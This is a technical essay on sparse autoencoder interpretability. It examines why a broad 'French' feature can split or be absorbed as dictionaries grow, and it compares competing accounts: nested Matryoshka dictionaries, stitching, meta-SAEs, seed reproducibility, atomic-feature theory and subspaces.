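The third feature lowers L0 in every row, but it shortens the description only if French and cooking occur together about two and a half times as often as chance would predict. Judged by description length, French recipes justify a separate feature if French text is unusually likely to be about cooking.

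In the language-topic example, adding up the entropies of the individual features gives 12.8 bits per text for the 110 features and 11.4 for the 1,000 combinations. Calculated this way, the criterion favours the combinations, even though languages and topics are independent. But the calculation ignores the fact that every text has exactly one language and one topic. A better code would send the language first and then the topic, which takes log₂ 10 + log₂ 100, or 9.97 bits. Naming one of the 1,000 combinations also takes 9.97 bits. With the two descriptions equally long, the criterion favours the 110 features because their dictionary is smaller.

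The criterion's result for French can therefore depend on the code. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a code for hierarchies in which the description includes "bird" only if "animal" is active. This code always takes fewer bits than separate features for birds and other animals, although it activates more features. A similar code would allow "French" and "French recipe" to fire together, but the saving can be tiny. If 10% of tokens are French and a tenth of those come from recipes, the hierarchical code takes 0.516 bits per token and the separate features take 0.517.

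Their own experiment used images of handwritten digits. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, the one with the shortest description had features that resembled pen strokes, which many digits can share. Wider and sparser SAEs had features that looked like whole digits from the training data. This resembles the wide limit in Dorrell's theory, where features shift from describing shared parts to describing individual examples.

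### What the pressure to split depends on

The argument depends on the sparsity constraint discouraging a second active feature. If a TopK SAE may use two features on every text in the language-topic example, the 110 features already give a perfect reconstruction, so adding features for combinations doesn't improve it. If it may use only 1.8 on average, a fifth of the texts can use only one feature, and the most common combinations would need features of their own.

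A real token probably has many more properties than its language and topic, so even with k = 32, merging French and recipes into one feature would free a place for another property. Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in a toy SAE that had no L1 penalty but could use only two features per input on average, slightly fewer than the average of 2.14 in the inputs.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used artificial data with an average of 11 active features to test the effect of the limit. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features exactly. At an L0 of 5, every feature it learned was a mixture of several true ones. At 18, it also mixed features, but many were still correct. This suggests that setting L0 too low does more harm than setting it too high. But nobody knows the right L0 for a language model, and it may differ between French and English text if the SAE or model represents one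 in more detail.

The argument also assumes that the combined properties have strengths in a fixed ratio. Suppose French always has strength 1, while cooking has strength 0.5 in some recipes and 1.5 in others. A single feature with equal parts of French and cooking would leave an average squared error of about 0.125 and lower the L1 norm by 0.59 on average, so merging would help only if the penalty weight α were above roughly 0.2. An SAE with enough room can avoid the error by using two combined features, one for each cooking strength. A larger dictionary could therefore contain several features for French recipes that differ only in how strongly the text is about cooking.

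In the small networks in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, a stronger L1 penalty led to less splitting, even though it increases the benefit of reducing activations. The feature count levelled off with a strong penalty and kept growing with a weak one. The threshold was between 0.01 and 0.1 on the paper's scale, and a penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

The count in that study is the exponential of the entropy of the features' shares of total activation, not the number of dictionary entries, so rarely active features add little to it. In the language-topic example, it would be 63 for the dictionary of 110 features and 1,000 for the dictionary of combinations. A count that levels off therefore suggests that larger dictionaries did not replace broad features wholesale, but it can't rule out that the feature for one rare language split.

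Dorrell's theory suggests one reason for the result. A stronger penalty enlarges the region around the offset in which tokens need no feature, which leaves fewer activations to divide. The SAEs' encoder and decoder also shared weights, which may have contributed, because *Superposition as Lossy Compression* notes that sharing weights can prevent absorption. Absorbing "aussi" requires the French feature's encoder to exclude that word while its decoder still represents French in general, which is impossible if the two are the same. However, shared weights may worsen the reconstruction.

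### Keeping the coarse feature with nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, introduced briefly in the previous section, change the objective so that broad features survive. They add up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries:

Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖², summed over the chosen sizes m

The reconstruction x̂_m uses only the first m features. Suppose the chosen sizes in the language-topic example are 110 and 1,110. The first 110 features have to reconstruct a French recipe by themselves, so the French feature must fire even if the larger dictionary has a feature for French recipes. Once the French and recipe features are both active, the combined feature adds nothing to the reconstruction.

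Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with five nested sizes, from 2,048 to 65,536 features, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They compared them with several ordinary designs, including BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens so that the number can vary from token to token. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
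| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAEs were also better at removing one concept without damaging others, and their features were about as easy to interpret as those of BatchTopK. However, their reconstructions were slightly worse, and they took about 50% longer to train. The worse reconstructions affected the language model's predictions less than would be expected from the reconstruction error. At higher L0, the model's loss was comparable to its loss with reconstructions from ordinary SAEs.

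The method should protect a language feature only if the feature appears in one of the smaller dictionaries. Under the earlier frequency relation, a language would need to make up about one token in 2,048 to have an even chance of getting a feature in the smallest dictionary. French could easily be that common, but Faroese, at 20 tokens per million, would probably get a feature only in the full dictionary of 65,536. The objective would then do nothing to stop other features in the same outer group from absorbing tokens that belong to the Faroese feature. This is a prediction from the objective, because the absorption tests used English letters rather than languages.

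Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a different trade-off in layer 2 of the same model. They compared Matryoshka SAEs with ordinary TopK SAEs, some of which they pruned to keep only the most important features. The Matryoshka SAEs had better reconstructions, but the pruned SAEs had features that were easier to interpret. Each training step also took about 1.25 times as long for the Matryoshka SAEs. The two studies used different layers and SAE designs, and Peter and Søgaard trained on 50 million tokens instead of 500 million, so the results don't show whether nesting generally helps or harms reconstruction.

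Nesting also doesn't guarantee that the same French feature will reappear. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that these SAEs may not learn the same features across training runs or levels of sparsity. Someone who finds a broad French feature in one of them should still check whether it also appears in a second run.

### Choosing a less sparse dictionary

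People who use published SAEs can't change the objective, but they can often choose among several values of L0. In the first-letter tests on Gemma Scope, features in very sparse dictionaries had high specificity and low sensitivity, while those in less sparse dictionaries had the reverse. The average F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and about 50 to 100 in later layers. Moving to a less sparse dictionary might therefore make a French feature fire on some of the French text it had missed, but also more often on other text.

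The best L0 also varied between letters. Rare letters such as z had their highest F1 scores in the sparsest dictionaries, while other letters did best at an L0 of about 30 to 50. If languages follow the same pattern, the dictionary with the best French feature may have a poor one for Faroese. No dictionary size or sparsity removed absorption completely.

The best dictionary for interventions may be different again. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off the feature for the correct letter and switching on the feature for another. This worked better with dictionaries of about 16,000 features than with about 65,000, and best at an L0 between 75 and 150. A smaller and less sparse dictionary may therefore be a better starting point for steering with a single French feature, although it will have fewer features for distinctions within French.

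## Whether the coarse feature belongs to the model: the competing accounts

The training objective explains how a dictionary can lack a broad French feature even if the model has a French direction, but it doesn't show that the model has one. Researchers disagree about what dictionary entries correspond to, and therefore about what a split means. The broad feature could be a coarse approximation of several finer ones, or the finer ones could be mixtures that contain the broad one. Larger dictionaries might eventually recover both, or the right unit might not be a single entry.

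### The small dictionary as a summary

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features". Many of these would form clusters with similar directions, and a dictionary too small to include a whole cluster would cover it with a single, more general feature. The directions in a cluster are similar because the features have similar effects on the output. Features for full stops in different contexts, for example, would all promote tokens that begin with a space and a capital letter. Features for French news and French recipes would both promote French words, and a small dictionary would have one "French" feature for both.

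These features recur in a second model, which is the main evidence that they are more than an accident of one model. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of 4,096 features from their two transformers, using about 41 million tokens. The main Arabic feature had a correlation of 0.91 with its closest match in the other model. The correlation was 0.92 for both DNA and Hebrew, and 0.85 for base64. All four are well above the median of 0.72 for all features. The median for single neurons was 0.46.

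These correlations can't show that 4,096 features is the right dictionary size for dividing Arabic or base64. Both dictionaries had the same size and the same L1 penalty, so they could have made the same arbitrary divisions. A close match between two dictionaries of 512 features would be equally good evidence for the coarse feature. The four features are also a favourable sample, since Bricken and colleagues chose ones that were easy to analyse.

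The two transformers also shared an architecture and a training set, which Bricken and colleagues call the most minimal version of universality. They point out that their base64 and hexadecimal features resemble neurons in models with a different activation function, and that other researchers had already found French and German features. These comparisons involve less similar models, but they rest on descriptions instead of measured correlations. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether a model is really composed of features or features are only a convenient description of it.

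A more serious problem with the conjecture is that growing dictionaries may not converge on anything in the model. According to the optimality theory in the previous section, a dictionary with an L1 penalty keeps dividing its features until each ray of data has its own. In the example of ten languages and a hundred topics, the large dictionary has 1,000 features, each a combination of a language and a topic, while the small one, which the conjecture treats as a summary, has the 110 true directions from which the texts were built.

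### Moving features from one dictionary to another

Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to find out what a larger dictionary adds. They insert features from the larger dictionary into a smaller one, as in their Gemma Scope comparison described earlier, and check whether the reconstruction error falls. If it does, that would mean the features supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked.

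They applied this to eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. In the dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the dictionary of 768, and features of this kind usually reduced the error. One of them fires on "make sure". On text where it fires, the smaller dictionary's mean squared error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's rises only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller dictionary had therefore left out part of the information about "make sure" rather than covering it with a vaguer feature. This counts against treating a small dictionary as a complete summary.

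When features in the two dictionaries closely matched, Leask and colleagues linked them and exchanged each linked group as a whole. If one French feature were linked to three narrower ones, they would remove it from the smaller dictionary and add the three. By adding the new features and then exchanging the linked groups, they moved gradually from 768 features to 12,288. Both kinds of change lowered the error on average. Adding features increased the number active on each token, while exchanging groups usually reduced it. Some of the extra entries in a larger dictionary thus capture new information, and others describe old information more sparsely.

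In some of the linked groups, a feature in the larger dictionary resembled several features in the smaller one, which suggested that the larger dictionary had combined simpler features instead of splitting a coarser one.

### Decomposing the features themselves

To test for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. Theirs had 2,304 features and used the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It rebuilt each direction from about four components on average. The components of a feature for Albert Einstein included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. A feature for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

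GPT-4o-mini then tried to recognise features from descriptions of their components. It chose the right one of five descriptions for 73% of a sample of 1,000 features, against 20% for guessing. The components also had similar directions to features in an ordinary dictionary of 3,072 entries. So the features of a large dictionary can be described, at least roughly, as sums of features from a small one.

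The same method could recover a French feature that had disappeared. In the language-topic example, a meta-SAE with 110 features, two of them active for each direction, could rebuild all 1,000 combined directions perfectly, and one of its features would be French. If the French features in a real dictionary decomposed this way, that would be a reason to think the broad French feature is more basic than the narrower ones it supposedly splits into.

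Evidence from a meta-SAE would not be conclusive, because a meta-SAE has its own dictionary size and sparsity, and different settings could give different components. The meta-SAE that Leask and colleagues trained explained only 55.47% of the variance in the directions, and the rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Finding a shared component also wouldn't show that the model computes with it separately. The directions for Einstein and for Germany might overlap just because both make some of the same words more likely.

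Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features. They are unsure whether such a list exists, and they recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Their experiments covered only two language models and no very large SAEs.

### Changing only the random seed

A canonical French feature should also reappear when only the SAE's starting weights change. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their starting weights, pairing their features one-to-one. They counted a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its partner. By this standard, two dictionaries of 32,768 features for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features,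 and dictionaries of 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%.

Many of the features that didn't recur were still easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest match in the other run fired on short fragments inside longer words. So if a dictionary has no French feature, another training run might have produced one.

Two dictionaries for the same model also shared a smaller proportion of their features as they grew. This is some evidence against the idea that larger dictionaries approach a true set of features. But longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries were trained on the same amount of data as smaller ones, so some of the decline may reflect less training for each feature. The number of shared features can also rise while their proportion falls.

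Paulo and Belrose also learned from the developers of Gemma Scope that all its SAEs started from the same random seed. This weakens the evidence that the top Chinese and Korean features are robust, since that evidence comes from comparing Gemma Scope dictionaries. Dictionaries of the same size may have agreed partly because they started from the same weights.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues measured how often individual features recur across training runs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights, and did the same for other designs. The table shows the shares of features that reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs ("stable") and in at most 5% ("unstable"). A feature counted as reappearing in another run if any decoder direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7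 with its own.

| SAE design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features mattered less to the model. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for unstable features firing less often, and the loss still rose much less. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, so a feature that fires throughout French passages should be more reproducible than one for a word ending such as "-eux". But rarer features were also less stable, and French is rare in the English web text on which these SAEs were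 trained, so even a broad French feature might not recur reliably.

The dictionaries with an L1 penalty were the most reproducible. Bricken and colleagues used that penalty, which may help explain why their features matched so well across models. But optimality theory predicts that hierarchies will split under the same penalty. A hundred training runs could all replace the French feature with the same features for French recipes, news and law. Reproducibility would then show that the objective has a consistent solution, but not that the model uses those divisions.

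The solution an SAE finds still depends on the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many features still received plausible labels. Stability is therefore better evidence than a convincing label that a French feature reflects something the model learned.

### The theory that atomic features exist

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, accept that dictionaries vary but explain it differently. In their theory, the model has a fixed list of atomic features, and each dictionary recovers only some of them.

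The theory assumes that there is a list of M directions, and that the model's representation of every text is an exact sum of at most K of them, with activations that are never negative. The directions must also be distinct enough that two different sums of this kind never give the same vector. Otherwise, nobody could work out from the vector which features were active.

They prove from this postulate that the list is unique in a strong sense. If the texts are varied enough, no other dictionary of any size can describe them all exactly with fewer than K features per text. A dictionary with fewer than M entries can describe them all exactly only if it uses at least 2K features for some texts.

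The theorem does not apply to the language-topic example, where 1,000 combined features describe each text with one feature instead of two, because the texts there are not varied enough. French and recipes always have strength 1, so all French recipes lie on a single ray, and one feature can fit them. If the two strengths varied independently, French recipes would fill part of a plane, and no finite set of features could fit each of them exactly with a single feature.

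Real text probably falls between these cases. Its properties vary in strength, but the theorem also requires every possible combination of K atoms to occur. With K = 20, that would include texts in 20 languages at once.

A practical SAE has far fewer than M features and reconstructs activations only approximately. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove a second result, the recovery principle. If an SAE that may use K features at a time has a loss within a constant factor of the lowest possible, it will approximately recover the most common atoms in its training data. A larger dictionary will keep these atoms and add rarer ones. A feature for a common language such as French should therefore appear in small dictionaries and remain in larger ones.

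The guarantee covers an atom if its frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms too rare to fit in the dictionary. This guarantee can be weak. If the frequency of the nth most common atom is proportional to 1/n², the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with the square root of the dictionary size. Ignoring the constant, that gives 64 atoms for a dictionary of 4,096 features and 362 for one of 131,072. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of atoms than the guarantee covers.

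Peng and colleagues extend the principle to hierarchies, in which a child feature fires only when its parent does. Suppose the parent is French and its two children are news and fiction. A dictionary with room for one feature learns a mixture that fires on all French text. With room for two, it learns French news and French fiction, each combined with the French direction, and no feature fires on all French text. With room for three, it can learn the parent and both children separately, so the broad French feature returns. This takes only one more entry than the split, however many children there are, but it also requires one more feature to be active on every French text.

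### How the atomic theory fared in tests

The tests used two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of nine sizes on each model, from 512 to 131,072 features. They then checked how many features of the 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in all five larger dictionaries, counting two features as a match if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7. They found such matches for 72.6% of the Gemini features and 69.4% of the Nemotron features.

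That threshold is too loose to rule out splitting. In the language-topic example, the French direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the direction for French recipes. All 110 features of the small dictionary would therefore count as persisting in the dictionary of 1,000 combinations, even though it has no feature for French alone.

Comparing activations avoids this problem. A French feature that fires on 10% of texts and a French-recipe feature that fires on 0.1% have a correlation of only about 0.1. When Peng and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.7 between activations, 59.7% of the Gemini features and 66.4% of the Nemotron features persisted at every size. This is better evidence that larger dictionaries keep many of the features that smaller ones find.

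Between 26% and 59% of directions also matched across dictionaries trained on different collections of text. The median for principal components, the directions along which each collection varies most, was 1%. We would expect less agreement between the dictionaries if SAE features only summarised the variation in their training data.

Some coarse features vanished and then returned, as the theory predicts. The clearest example is a feature for the prefix "a" in the Gemini dictionaries. The table shows the share of cases on which the broadest "a" feature fired, for four longer prefixes:

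| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary with 2,048 features, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired instead of the broad "a" feature in most cases. At 131,072, these prefixes still had separate features, but the broad feature fired alongside them. Someone who stopped at 2,048 features would have concluded that the split was permanent.

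The limit on active features also changed in this series. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 per text in dictionaries of up to 4,096 features, 64 in the next three sizes and 128 in the two largest. When they allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. They suggest that feature splitting may result mainly from too tight a limit. If so, a French feature that has vanished from a dictionary might return in one of the same size that allows more active features.

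The hierarchies in these tests consisted of prefixes, cities and biological species, not languages. The tests also used embeddings of whole texts, which may be organised differently from a language model's activations at each token. Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural place to test the theory next. Their analysis of the smaller dictionaries used the features of the largest one as stand-ins for atoms, so it can't show whether those features would survive in a dictionary of a million features.

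### Why the theories disagree about hierarchies

Dorrell argues that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", whereas Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent-child pairs in their largest Gemini dictionary. One chain ran from food to potatoes to hash browns. They identified the pairs from correlations between activations, so some children may occasionally fire without their parents, which Dorrell's condition permits. But the theories differ more in how they impose sparsity.

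Dorrell's argument that tilting a French-recipe feature towards French lowers the training loss assumes an L1 penalty. The argument holds for any positive penalty weight, because every unit of activation then adds to the loss.

Peng and colleagues instead limit the number of active features to K and don't penalize their use within that limit. As long as a text doesn't need more than K features, merging French and recipes brings no benefit and wastes dictionary entries that could represent rarer atoms. The pressure to split returns only if the limit is too low.

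Peng and colleagues attribute the cluster of San Francisco features in Claude 3 Sonnet to a sparsity penalty that was too high. Dorrell's argument implies that a lower L1 penalty would weaken the incentive to merge features but not eliminate it. Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs have a similar problem because their training loss penalizes each active feature. If the French feature disappeared from the larger Gemma Scope dictionaries, we would still know little about whether it would return in a TopK dictionary with a high limit on active features.

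The limit also poses a problem for the atomic theory, since nobody knows K for a real model. If a tight limit mixes the atoms, loosening it should make training runs agree more. But in the GPT-2 experiments, raising the limit from 32 to 80 reduced the stable share from 62% to 50%. The theory could still be right if the limit was already too loose for that layer, or if 16,384 entries were too few to use the extra places. Separating these possibilities would require varying dictionary size and the limit together, with several seeds for each combination.

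### Treating a group or a subspace as the unit

The French features might change from one dictionary to the next while the information they jointly represent stays the same. Researchers could then treat the whole group as the unit of analysis. In Anthropic's 2025 circuit study of multilingual prompts, researchers grouped related features by hand. If one French feature splits into three, all three can join the group, and the group's role in the explanation need not change.

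The weakness of a hand-made group is that the researcher chooses its boundaries. Someone could add features for accented letters or for France, and ablating the group would still damage French text. Ablating two French features together can do more damage than ablating them separately, which is a reason to study them together, but it doesn't show which other features belong with them.

The subspace spanned by a group of directions, meaning all the vectors they can produce in combination, depends less on how a dictionary divides the group than the individual directions do. Suppose one SAE represents French with four directions at right angles, and another uses four directions that each mix all of the first four equally, with different plus and minus signs. Each direction in one set can have a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every direction in the other. No pair would count as a match at a threshold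 of 0.7, although the two sets span the same four-dimensional subspace.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this among their unstable features. Few of these features recurred individually, but the main directions of the subspace they spanned in one run also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. To test whether a shared subspace could cause the instability, they built artificial data from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

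The subspaces in GPT-2 were much larger than a plane. Their effective dimension was about 60% of the whole activation space's, compared with about 80% for the stable features. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would contain about 60% of the squared length of any direction, so considerable overlap between runs would occur by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that a shared subspace may not explain every unstable feature.

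The test would be more demanding for a single language. If a dictionary had 60 French features in a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction would have, on average, about 2.6% of its squared length in their subspace. Finding 80% of the length of another run's French features there would be strong evidence that both runs had found the same French subspace.

A group may also represent something continuous. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study concepts that form a curve or surface (a manifold) in activation space instead of lying along separate directions. An SAE can represent a manifold with a few features that together span it, or with many features that each cover a small region. The SAEs they examined mixed the two, which makes the shape hard to see from any single feature.

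French could have such a structure if, for example, its activations all had length one and shifted gradually from a casual direction to a formal direction at right angles to it. One feature halfway between would leave an error of up to 0.71. Three evenly spaced features would reduce the largest error to 0.26, and nine to 0.09. Two features along the casual and formal directions would leave no error, but both would have to fire on most French text. A larger dictionary could therefore keep adding French features that divide the curve more finely, without finding any new category of French.

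Peng and colleagues reply that a curve doesn't rule out atomic features. Features with unrelated directions can trace a curve if their activations rise and fall together. The researchers recovered curves for dates and colours from small sets of their features. So even if French text produced a curved pattern, the model might have built it from a few atomic features.

### What should happen to French as the dictionary grows

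The accounts make different predictions, at least in their simplest forms:

| Account | The broad French feature | The narrower French features |
|---|---|---|
| Small dictionaries summarise true features | Splits and doesn't return | Increase until the dictionary has found them all, and keep similar directions |
| SAEs have no canonical units | Persists or disappears depending on size and sparsity | Include combinations that break down into French and something else |
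| Atomic features exist | Persists, or returns after a split if enough features can be active | Remain alongside the broad feature and lose the French part of their directions |
| The unit is a group or subspace | May change from one dictionary to the next | Divide French differently, but together span much the same subspace |

The cosines between the narrower features are more useful for distinguishing these accounts than the number of French features, which could rise under all of them. In the language-topic example, the features for French recipes and French law have a cosine of 0.5 because both contain the French direction. If a larger dictionary recovered French, recipes and law as separate features, the cosines between them would fall to zero.

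Peng and colleagues saw a similar fall among their prefix features, from a median cosine of 0.144 in the dictionary of 32,768 features to 0.008 in the largest. Repeating the measurement on French would require TopK dictionaries of several sizes, a high limit on active features and more than one seed. If the cosines fell towards zero as a feature for all French returned, there would be good reason to think the broad feature is one of the model's own units. If they stayed high at every size and no such feature returned, the conjecture that the fine features are tightly clustered would fit better, provided that raising the limit further made no difference.
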